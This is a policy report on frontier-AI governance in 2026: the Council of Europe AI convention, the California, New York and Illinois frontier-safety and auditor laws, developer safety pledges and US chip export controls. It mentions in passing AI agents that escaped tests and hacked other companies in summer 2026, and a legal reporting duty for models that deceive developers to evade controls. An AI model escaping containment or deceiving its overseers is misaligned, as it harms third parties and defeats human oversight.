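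The gap is widest for developers. Of the twenty jurisdictions, only the EU legally requires them to evaluate their models. Nearly all the public bodies in the sample that run their own model evaluations lack the power to act on what they find. Binding duties usually fall on those who buy, deploy or host AI products. Prohibitions concern what people do with AI nearly four times as often as what an AI system can do. For example, police can enforce a ban on using a model to make a weapon once somebody has tried, but a ban on releasing a model capable of this would require testing it before release. Eleven jurisdictions have at least one provision in each of the four areas the study covered, but only five have more than one in each.

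These counts are limited because they give a criminal ban the same weight as a minor reporting duty. They also list France and Germany separately, although EU law already applies there, which gives both countries less reason to write their own evaluation duties. The study leaves out defence and national security, and it measures what the legal texts say, which may differ from what developers do. It also ended three days before the Commission's enforcement powers began. Other governments might copy the EU more readily after a successful enforcement case, since so far they have had only the text to judge.

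### Leicht's objection

Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, thinks middle powers should stop trying to constrain frontier developers through their own laws. As Schwab and colleagues summarize his argument, this strategy was always marginal and has become counterproductive. The EU tried hardest, but it has repeatedly delayed its law and will find it politically difficult to enforce against American developers. Treaties cannot help, because the US government considers control over its own AI industry a strategic necessity. Leicht adds that earlier EU technology laws spread partly because few politicians abroad paid attention to them, which is no longer true of AI. He concludes that these governments should focus on how people and companies in their own countries use AI.

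Schwab and colleagues answer only part of this. They accept that a middle power acting alone cannot write a treaty that binds frontier developers. But they say nobody could properly judge the sceptical case until there was a record of what these governments had enacted. They treat whether governments have enacted rules as a separate question from whether rules are a good idea. They also think states can close many gaps at home without waiting for global agreement on which capabilities to prohibit, and can build the reporting and testing arrangements that a later agreement would need.

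The data from Schwab and colleagues can support either side. They treat the concentration of duties on users and deployers as a gap in the law, but Leicht recommends something close to it. A duty on developers would do little for Kenya or Chile if a developer could ignore it or leave the market and lose almost nothing. The reply is stronger for arrangements that work without a developer's consent, such as a national body that tests public models and can tell hospitals or banks not to use them.

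The EU is the important exception, and Leicht's account of it is partly out of date. The July 2026 delays applied to high-risk systems, but the frontier rules took effect on schedule, and the two leading American developers answered the Commission's questions. Answering questions requires little of them, so a decision to fine OpenAI or restrict one of its models would test Leicht's claim about politics much better. Bloomberg expects even opening proceedings to raise tensions with Washington. In the November newsletter, Uuk cites a *Financial Times* report that Virkkunen is also pursuing global rules through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, because incidents like the one at Hugging Face cross borders and will probably happen again.

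## The Council of Europe convention: the first AI treaty and its missing ratifications

Unlike the AI Act, a treaty needs the consent of the developers' own governments. The United States has signed the first treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, but the treaty was still not in force at the start of December 2026. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries, produced it. The organisation is separate from the EU, though all 27 EU countries belong to it. Its earlier treaties on data protection and cybercrime attracted members far beyond Europe.

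### Who negotiated it

A Council of Europe committee began studying the idea of an AI convention in 2019. Its successor negotiated the text between June 2022 and March 2024, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025). The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers adopted the convention on 17 May 2024 and opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September. The EU formally adopted the AI Act on 13 June, four weeks after the convention was adopted, but the European Parliament had already voted on the Act in March.

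According to the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), the organisation's 46 members, the EU and eleven other states took part in the talks: the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Argentina, Peru, Uruguay, Australia, Japan, Israel and the Holy See. Sixty-eight representatives of civil society and industry attended as observers. The organisation had opened the talks to non-European states that shared its "values and aims", and China was not among them. China can't simply sign now, because a state that did not take part in the talks can join only once the treaty is in force, and only if the ministers invite it and every existing party agrees.

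### What a government promises

Most of the duties in the convention (Council of Europe, 2024) require each party to "adopt or maintain" measures towards goals such as equality, privacy, transparency, accountability and reliable systems. Where an AI system could significantly affect human rights, the people concerned must be able to get enough information to contest its decisions, and they must have an authority to complain to.

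Article 16 is the convention's closest provision to a frontier safety rule. It requires measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, including tests before first use "where appropriate". Each party must also consider whether a ban or moratorium is needed for some uses, though it need not impose one. The convention has no separate rules for general-purpose models.

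The treaty lets a government "maintain" measures as well as "adopt" them, so one that considers its present law good enough does not have to pass anything new. The explanatory report, which is a guide and not an authoritative interpretation, says that guidance and other non-binding steps can count as measures, and that the treaty creates no new human rights.

The convention provides for only light supervision. Each party must have an independent domestic body to oversee compliance, and must report within two years to a Conference of the Parties, a meeting of all the governments that have joined. The conference can make recommendations but cannot give orders. The parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice.

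### The choice on private firms

A party must apply the whole convention to its public authorities and to firms acting on their behalf. For all other firms, Article 3(1)(b) requires it to "address risks and impacts", either by applying the convention's principles and obligations to them directly or by taking "other appropriate measures". The party must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and may change it at any time. According to the explanatory report, the second option does not necessarily require legislation, and voluntary measures may be enough.

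Suppose a company licenses one model to an immigration ministry and to a private recruitment agency. The full convention covers the ministry's use in every country that is party to it, but covers the agency's use only if the government has chosen the first option. Under the second, the government might answer a complaint about biased hiring by pointing to an industry code.

Only three signatories have declared how they will cover private firms, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. The EU will apply the convention's obligations to these firms through the AI Act. Norway will also apply them directly, while Ukraine chose other measures.

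The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, objected to this arrangement. CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* quotes the Assembly's regret that the convention "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors".

### How much of this was American

The published drafts offer only circumstantial evidence that the United States secured the choice on private firms. In the version sent to the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe in March 2024, Article 3 already separated public authorities from private firms. The December 2023 draft, reproduced in Digital Policy Alert's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, shows that negotiators still disagreed over other wording that touched on companies. It gives the rival wordings in brackets without indicating which government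 wanted which. One proposed passage for the preamble condemned some states' repressive use of AI, "often by leveraging private sector tools". The final preamble opposes repressive use without mentioning those states or the private sector.

Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the setting of the negotiations affected how the treaty covers private actors. That fits American influence, and so does the clause on private actors itself, because a government with no general federal AI law could join without asking its legislature to pass one. Another clause, which lets countries with federal systems limit what they promise on behalf of their states or provinces, would also suit the United States. But according to the explanatory report, such clauses date back to a 1951 refugee treaty, so this one is weak evidence of a special concession.

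The declarations point the other way. Ukraine, a member of the Council of Europe, is the only signatory to have chosen the looser option, and none of the five non-European states that signed has declared anything. The flexibility evidently appealed to members as well. Meta.mk's *Македонија ја потпиша Рамковната конвенција на Советот на Европа за вештачка интелигенција* reports that when North Macedonia signed in May 2026, its justice minister, Igor Filkov, particularly welcomed the freedom to adapt measures to national legal systems. The drafts and declarations show at most that the negotiators wrote a clause the United States could accept, not that American negotiators wrote it.

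### Security, defence and research

The convention excludes national defence entirely. Parties also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, although these must still respect international law. According to the explanatory report, the convention still covers dual-use systems when people use them for other purposes. But the capabilities that worry governments most, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, are the ones they are most likely to treat as security matters. The American order of June 2026 on Anthropic's models came from the office that runs export controls, which exist largely for national security.

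The third exclusion covers research and development on systems not yet available for use. It has an exception for testing that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. An AI agent that breaks out of a test and into a company's files could well come under that exception, since the files may hold personal data. The convention is arguably clearer on this point than the AI Act, because lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to the escapes of summer 2026. The duty under the convention would still fall on the developer's government, and only if that government had joined the convention.

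### Why the EU's ratification counts for so little

The convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. It enters into force on the first day of the month after three months have passed since that requirement was met. If four more ratifications had arrived in mid-December 2026, the three months would have ended in mid-March and the treaty would have taken effect on 1 April 2027.

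The treaty record of 23 October 2026 shows 21 signatories and one ratification, which the EU deposited on 15 May 2026. No other ratification had become public by the start of December. The EU counts towards the five ratifications needed for the convention to enter into force, but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe member states, because it is not a member state.

| Who may ratify | Signed | Ratified | Counts towards the three |
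|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 1 | 1 | No |
| Its 27 member states | 0 | 0 | Yes, but EU law keeps them out for now |
| The 19 other Council of Europe members | 15 | 0 | Yes |
| The 11 other negotiating states | 5 | 0 | No |

The EU joined in place of its member states. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) states that the convention largely overlaps with the AI Act and could affect it. EU law gives the Union exclusive power to conclude such agreements, so "only the Union should become a party". The convention will therefore apply in France and Germany through the EU's membership. The European Parliament had consented in March by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

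This choice made the threshold much harder to reach. The drafters seem to have expected EU countries to join individually, because Article 27 has a rule for "Parties which are members of the European Union". Any three of the 27 EU countries would have met the requirement for member states. Instead, the three must come from the 19 Council of Europe members outside the EU, such as Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom.

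The EU decision includes a fallback that could let member states ratify the treaty, but too late to count towards the threshold for its entry into force. The EU wants 27 votes in the Conference of the Parties, one for each member state. If it doesn't get them, the European Commission should propose that the member states be allowed to join as well. But the conference will settle its voting rules only after the treaty has entered into force.

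Of the 15 signatories that could supply the three ratifications, several have little administrative capacity to spare, and three (Andorra, Liechtenstein and San Marino) are microstates. North Macedonia still planned to analyse its own law before ratifying. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) lists parliamentary votes, consultation between ministries, legal reviews and sometimes new legislation as the usual obstacles. It also suggests that governments may have a political reason for caution, because ratification would start the work of the conference, which could gradually turn deliberately vague wording into shared expectations.

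Two years is not unusually slow for a treaty to gather ratifications. The Council of Europe's data protection convention opened for signature in January 1981 and entered into force in 1985. But AI models have changed far more since the AI convention opened for signature in September 2024 than data processing did in the early 1980s.

### What the American signature does

The United States signed on the first day, 5 September 2024, under President Biden. Article 30 makes signature subject to ratification, which in the United States normally requires the consent of two-thirds of the Senate for a treaty of this kind. Until it ratifies, the United States has only a signatory's limited duty not to undermine the treaty. It could end that duty by announcing that it does not intend to join, as it did in 2002 with the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. Ratification would not have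 immediate effect either, since the EU has ratified the convention and does not yet have to apply it.

If the Senate consented and the treaty took effect, the United States could choose "other appropriate measures" for private firms and cite existing consumer law, company safety policies and the voluntary White House accord. Other parties might object that these do not fulfil the treaty's purpose, and the conference might recommend stronger measures, but it could not compel OpenAI or Washington to adopt them. The convention would then cover a state that hosts AI developers, but it might not change how any of them builds or releases a model.

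### Two explanations for a weak result

One explanation is that the negotiators accepted weaker obligations so that more states would sign. If we count the EU as its 27 members, the signatures cover 47 of the 57 states that took part. Mujib Jimoh, an international lawyer whose analysis Portfolio summarises, calls the result "expressive hard law". It has the form of a binding treaty but so far works mainly as a statement of values. A government can sign and present itself as a supporter of the first AI treaty without having to change its laws immediately.

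The treaty's light demands account for the signatures better than for the missing ratifications, since a text that asks for so little should also be easy to ratify. Governments may have held back because they got most of the credit when they signed. Ratification adds a parliamentary debate, a reporting duty and an oversight body, and brings them little further praise.

The choice of forum may also help explain the missing ratifications. Of the governments negotiating the treaty, only the United States could regulate a leading frontier developer at home, and the Council of Europe, unlike the bank regulators of 1987, had nothing to withhold from a country that stayed out. Its cybercrime convention, by contrast, gives members quicker access to electronic evidence held in other countries, which police forces want. The United States signed that treaty in 2001 and ratified it in 2006, so it will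 sometimes accept binding rules from the Council of Europe. The AI convention offers its parties consultation and information exchange, which are much less attractive.

The second explanation is more fundamental, because a stricter text would not have given the forum more power. If the negotiators had required every party to impose binding tests on private developers, the United States could have declined to sign, and American developers would be no more constrained than they are now. European governments might have had a stronger treaty among themselves, but the EU was already writing stricter rules of its own.

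Neither explanation makes the United States responsible for the delay, because three of the Council's members outside the EU and one more signatory could bring the convention into force without American approval. They have not treated it as urgent, and recent appeals suggest that European governments are looking elsewhere for rules on frontier AI. In September 2026, Finland and Norway led a call for independent testing before release, shared reporting of serious incidents and a possible world body with binding standards. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reports that Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore backed the call, while the United States and China were absent. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin campaign group, objected that a global agreement would take years to negotiate and that the EU and the American government could hold developers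 liable under existing law.

On 1 December, EU ministers also called for a global agreement on AI safety, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*. Norway, which led the September appeal with Finland, signed the Council of Europe's convention the day it opened for signature but has not yet ratified it.

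## Rules made where the developers are: US states and the firms themselves

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for frontier developers without waiting for a global agreement. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, so the state can regulate them directly, without negotiating a treaty or threatening to shut them out of a market. The three legislatures have about 500 members in total, and their laws apply to models used worldwide.

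### Three laws with a common core

In September 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, which Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes as the first state statute specifically on frontier AI safety. He had vetoed a broader bill in 2024. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that he objected because it set strict standards based on model size without enough regard to whether the models were used in high-risk settings. New York and Illinois borrowed most of SB 53.

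*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. The heavier duties apply to "large frontier developers", those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most duties concern catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The harm must result from the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

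Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the three laws. The table draws on it and on the statutory text published by the New York State Senate.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025; final version March 2026 | July 2026 |
| Starting date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 for registration; 1 January 2028 for frameworks and audits |
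| Developers covered | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Threshold for heavier duties | Revenue over $500 million | Same | Same |
| All developers publish | A report on each new model | Same | Same |
| Large developers also publish | A safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | Same | Same, plus a redacted audit report |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
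| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Registration | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Each of these laws requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risk, and to follow it, but leaves the safety standard to the developer. Suppose a developer's framework promises to test every new model for its ability to help make a pathogen. Skipping that test was only a broken promise before 2026, but it is now illegal in California, and the attorney general can sue. A developer that promised an easier test, however, only has to run the easier one. It can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

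The penalties are small for companies of this size. A developer just over the revenue threshold would pay at most 0.2 percent of its annual revenue for one violation in California. A developer with revenue of $50 billion would pay at most 0.002 percent, or $1 million, while the EU could fine the same company up to $1.5 billion.

SB 53 requires developers to report only a narrow set of incidents. They must report the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over the model only if somebody dies or is injured. They must also report harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. Finally, they must report a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A model that broke out of a test and hacked another company, as happened in the summer of 2026, would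 not clearly meet any of these conditions.

The state laws cover developers' internal work on models better than the EU's law does. California's definition of a developer applies from the start of training, while the main EU duties begin when a model reaches the market. California also requires large developers to regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. However, it keeps these summaries and all incident reports confidential, and will publish only anonymised, combined information on incidents, starting in January 2027.

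Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws effectively set a national standard, because developers will offer the same models in these states and everywhere else. Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40 percent of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). A company that has written a framework for California can use it in the other 49 states at almost no extra cost.

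### California licenses the auditors

Illinois will require audits from 2028, but few people are qualified to carry them out. Latham & Watkins warns that financial auditors may not understand AI safety, and that AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or enough independence. California addressed this shortage on 9 September 2026, when Newsom signed two laws on who may audit AI.

Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains how AB 1405 and SB 813 fit together. From January 2029, AB 1405 bars anyone from selling or conducting an audit of compliance with California law on AI without registering with the state. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or assign anyone who was responsible for the audited matter at the company within the past twelve months. SB 813 adds a voluntary upper tier of state-approved "independent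 verification organizations".

Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor, although an audit can help reduce a company's legal liability. A developer in California can still assess its own systems unless another law requires an audit. The laws therefore fall short of the case that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, made for them. She said the public could not expect industry to "simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

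Newsom went further nine days later, on 18 September, with an executive order that brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year. The order also raised the possibility of placing verification organisations inside frontier companies and of a government-verified "kill switch". According to Mondaq, the order suggests that the new laws may be only a minimum.

### The federal attempt to override the states

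Congress could override all of these laws, because a valid federal statute displaces conflicting state law (pre-emption). SB 53 includes a provision to that effect. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 President Trump acted without Congress, ordering the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told agencies to look for ways to withhold money from states whose laws his administration considered too burdensome.

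An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so this approach depends on the courts. The administration could argue that California is in effect regulating business in other states. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 2023, when it let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs even though nearly all the farms affected were elsewhere. A challenge to SB 53 would be even harder because several of the companies the law regulates are based in California.

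State politicians say they acted because Washington had not. When he signed the Illinois law, Governor JB Pritzker said that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation", according to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026). In a statement published by the California State Senate, Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, called Washington "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's risks. Lee and Hedlin found in October 2026 that two federal bills, the AI Incident Reporting Act and the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, had stalled.

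After the elections of 3 November 2026, the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, and any bill the old one has not passed by then lapses. New York's law and the first Illinois duties take effect on 1 January. Overriding them by ordinary federal legislation would normally take 60 votes in the Senate, and so support from both parties.

The effect of a federal override of state AI laws depends on whether it comes with a federal standard. Without one, frontier developers would have almost no safety duties specific to AI, while a federal standard could be stricter than the state laws it replaced. California and New York have prepared for a federal standard. Each can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with equivalent rules on incident reporting. A developer that chooses to follow the designated document breaks state law if it then fails to comply, so California could enforce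 guidance that the federal government cannot.

So far the states have little to designate as a federal substitute. In June 2026 Trump signed an order creating a government review of new frontier models, but the review is voluntary. Illinois may also be harder to satisfy. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in a version that predates final passage, allows a federal substitute only if it also requires independent audits.

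### Developers write the first drafts

The central idea of the state laws came from the companies. Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within nine months. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), promised to publish similar frameworks. SB 53 made the practice a legal duty about two years after Anthropic's framework appeared. The law's findings describe frameworks as an established voluntary practice among the major developers, but add that not all of these developers report consistently enough to protect the public.

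Voluntary promises are also easy to withdraw. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge in a new version of its framework that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The reasoning is familiar from Snidal's and Schelling's work on small groups. If several developers are almost level, one that pauses alone loses customers and barely reduces the danger. But developers are also most tempted to cut corners when competition is close, so the revised promise stops applying when people outside the company most need it.

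The companies made new promises in September 2026, after their agents had attacked other organisations during tests. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company and start before a model is finished. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to match this, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*. Amodei also proposed industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress and global cooperation, but a single company cannot deliver either.

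OpenAI had already asked for legislation on 9 September, when it supported both of California's new auditing laws and urged Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements, Xinhua reports. Such a federal law would bind competitors that had promised less, and it might replace a growing number of state laws with one set of rules. Both effects would benefit OpenAI, which is a reason to read the details closely, though it does not make the proposal a bad one.

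The White House Accord followed on 29 September, signed by Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Meta signed it after refusing to sign the EU's code of practice in 2025, which suggests that the Accord demands little. Lee and Hedlin note that the companies would apparently do most of the safety testing themselves, and that the government's role in checking the results is unclear. The main federal testing centre has an annual budget of $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a separate body, is working on ways to report incidents, but it is not a regulator.

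### How a pledge could become a duty

A pledge to the public is hard to enforce because nobody in particular has given anything in return. A contract avoids this problem. An outside evaluator whose contract guarantees access to a developer's models can sue if the developer shuts it out. The companies that rent computing capacity to OpenAI and Anthropic could also make safety tests a condition of supply. But the parties to a contract can agree to change it, and the people the tests protect have no say.

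Insurance could give developers a financial reason to keep safety commitments. Suppose an insurer charges a developer $120 million a year to cover claims for harm caused by its models, or $90 million if an approved auditor checks its safety work. If the audit costs $10 million, the developer saves $20 million by accepting it. If it later turned the auditor away, it would lose the discount and perhaps its coverage. This works only if courts would hold the developer liable and insurers can estimate the risk, which is difficult for disasters that have never happened. SB 813 could help if judges come to treat an audit as evidence of care.

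Governments can set conditions in their purchasing contracts. A federal agency could refuse to buy a model unless the developer agreed by contract to host outside evaluators. Procurement could also weaken existing rules. California's SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body, so the federal government could in principle exempt a company from part of the law by writing a conflicting term into a contract.

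A statute is the most reliable route because it also binds companies that never made the pledge. SB 53 already bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer could violate this ban if it announced embedded evaluators but secretly kept them away from its models. Openly cancelling the evaluators' access probably would not be a violation, unless the developer's safety framework still promised it.

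### Domestic practice before international agreement

The case for developing domestic rules before international ones draws on Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later advised the Trump White House. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) points out that because only a few firms build frontier systems, governments can oversee them without first creating a large new bureaucracy. These firms also show everyone else which capabilities are coming. Ball estimates that an AI capability becomes about ten times cheaper within a year, after which many more people can use it. The leading firms' practices are likely to become a benchmark for the rest of the industry.

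Ball proposes that governments authorise several private bodies to certify developers. Developers that opted in would have to meet a higher standard of care in return for protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. The private bodies would compete, since nobody yet knows which methods of oversight work. Ball also examines international governance but finds it inadequate as a framework for the transition to advanced AI. On this reasoning, negotiators have no tested method to agree on until some country finds an effective way to oversee developers.

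In bank regulation, national rules came before international ones, with American capital rules preceding the Basel Accord by several years. But the first national rule can also block cooperation between countries, as the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946 did with Britain on nuclear research.

SB 813 is the legislation closest to Ball's plan. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, its sponsor was Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when he published his proposal. The state laws depart from his advice by regulating models above a fixed amount of computation. Ball would regulate the whole company, because a fixed threshold eventually catches smaller firms as the frontier advances, and because developers update their models almost weekly. The $500 million revenue threshold for the heavier duties addresses his concern about smaller firms, but not the one about frequent updates.

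Critics of rules made where the developers are based worry about capture, in which an industry shapes its own regulation. Having only a few firms makes oversight easier, but it also makes lobbying easier to organise, and there is some evidence that lobbying worked in New York. Ha (2025), in *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*, reports that Hochul proposed scaling the bill back after the technology industry lobbied against it. She signed the original in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. The final version, which *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) dates to 27 March 2026, cut the maximum fines by nine-tenths. The earlier maximums were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

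California's law also lost an important audit duty, which would have started in 2030 according to another analysis from the California State Assembly. But the draft in that analysis counted only incidents that could kill or injure more than 100 people, and the final law lowered that threshold to 50, so it is broader in that respect. Illinois then adopted an audit duty that starts two years earlier than California's would have, which is hard to explain if the developers controlled the process. The industry is also divided. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed the California auditing laws that OpenAI supported, saying they would add to fragmentation while national and international standards were still developing.

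The more serious risk may be lenient auditing after a law passes. Illinois lets a developer choose and pay its own auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the result, but an auditor that wants to be rehired still has a reason to be lenient. Ball's competing certifiers would have the same incentive, because developers could choose the most lenient one, though he includes safeguards against this. Lee and Hedlin offer a better solution, in which an industry body or a government agency chooses and pays the auditors.

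Capture would matter more if these rules became the model for a treaty, because people in Kenya or Brazil have no vote in New York or California. Ball's reasoning is persuasive for testing and safety standards, where the methods are still immature, but less so for sharing information about incidents. Governments could start sharing that information now, and each would learn of dangers it could not have discovered at home.

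### Whether a state law can be international

A state law is domestic in form. The Constitution forbids American states to make treaties and requires them to get the consent of Congress for other agreements with foreign powers. Courts can strike down a state law that interferes with federal foreign policy, as the Supreme Court did in 2000 with a Massachusetts law aimed at companies doing business in Burma. If the United States and China agreed on AI rules, that agreement would probably override a conflicting California law.

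AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* suggests that California's SB 53 may reach conduct outside the state. The law's definition of catastrophic risk does not require the victims to be American. In his signing statement, quoted by the Future of Privacy Forum, Newsom spoke of California's role in shaping "well-balanced AI policies beyond our borders". New York's law applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, which could include a large Chinese developer's model if New Yorkers use it. But collecting a fine from a company in Hangzhou with no American assets would be difficult.

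Foreign governments gain few rights from these state laws. California may pass incident reports to its own legislature, governor and agencies and to the federal government, but its law does not mention foreign governments. New York may send them to "other governmental entities", which the state's regulators might argue includes the EU's AI Office. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly goes furthest, because it would give European rules legal consequences in Illinois without a treaty. A developer could satisfy one of the bill's requirements by agreeing to be bound by the safety and security rules adopted under Article 56 of the EU AI Act, which covers the code of practice.

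But a rule can reach across borders without giving foreign governments any rights, as the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models did. A state law is international in this sense to the extent that it changes what foreign users receive. SB 53 is arguably the first statute written specifically for frontier developers in a country that hosts them, since China's 2023 rules covered generative AI in general. It took effect five months after the EU's duties began to apply to new models. So far, though, it has mostly required documents that the leading developers were already publishing. The clearest new requirement in any of the three state laws is Illinois's annual audit, which does not start until 2028.

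## United States chip export controls and the Pax Silica group

The US government, unlike California, can control whom a data centre in Malaysia serves, because the chips in it depend on American technology. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described this kind of power in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Global networks tend to grow around a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect"). Their best-known case is SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury used SWIFT's records to trace terrorist money, and in 2012 Western governments had Iranian banks disconnected. Farrell and Newman add that a state needs an agency and legal powers to exploit its position. For chips,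 the United States has the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and decades of export law.

### How an American licence follows a foreign chip

Export law usually covers goods that leave a country's own territory. American law also covers many goods made abroad, through its foreign direct product rules. Under these rules, a foreign-made item needs an American licence if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. This applies even if the item contains no American parts.

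Suppose a German firm designs an AI processor, TSMC makes it in Taiwan, and a Brazilian company orders a thousand for a data centre in São Paulo. In December 2026 the seller would have to check four things.

1. **Performance.** The controls cover only advanced chips. A laptop processor would pass freely, but this one is fast enough to count.
2. **Production.** TSMC uses American machines and software, as every leading chip plant does, so the processor falls under American law.
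3. **Destination.** The rule for advanced computing chips applies worldwide, and since November BIS has required a licence for Brazil.
4. **Exemptions.** A buyer with an American parent company would escape the licence requirement. This buyer has none.

The three companies therefore need Washington's permission even for a sale that takes place entirely outside the United States. If they sold without it, BIS could fine them or cut them off from American goods, and TSMC could not run its plants for long without American equipment and spare parts. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay a $300 million penalty for selling Huawei millions of drives that it had made outside the United States.

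### Dutch and Japanese alignment

The controls on AI chips began on 7 October 2022, when BIS restricted China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment through two new foreign direct product rules and one expanded rule. Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries* (2022) noted that the measures were unilateral and that their long-term effect would depend on whether Japan, the EU, South Korea and Taiwan adopted similar ones. The controls were most vulnerable on equipment, because Japanese and Dutch firms could take much of the business if only American firms stopped selling to Chinese chip plants.

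American, Dutch and Japanese officials reached an understanding in January 2023 but never published its text. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment that July, and the Netherlands did the same in September for ASML's more advanced immersion lithography machines. The Dutch had withheld the even finer extreme-ultraviolet machines from China since 2019. Neither of the 2023 measures named China. No treaty connects the three countries' controls, so a Japanese exporter that breaks the rules answers to Japanese authorities under Japanese law. The nuclear suppliers' guidelines of 1978 work in much the same way.

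BIS, in turn, appears to have followed the Netherlands and Japan when it revised its controls in October 2023, adding equipment to match their lists, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). The same revision extended licensing requirements for chips to 43 countries. The 2022 limits had depended partly on how fast chips exchange data with one another, and Nvidia had responded by making versions for China with slower connections. BIS replaced that measure with performance density, roughly the computing power per unit of chip area.

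Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) explains that in December 2024 BIS claimed authority over more foreign-made items and added high-bandwidth memory to its list of controlled items. BIS exempted chipmaking equipment shipped from Japan, the Netherlands and about thirty other countries. This gave allies a good reason to have comparable controls, because those that did could continue licensing their own exporters.

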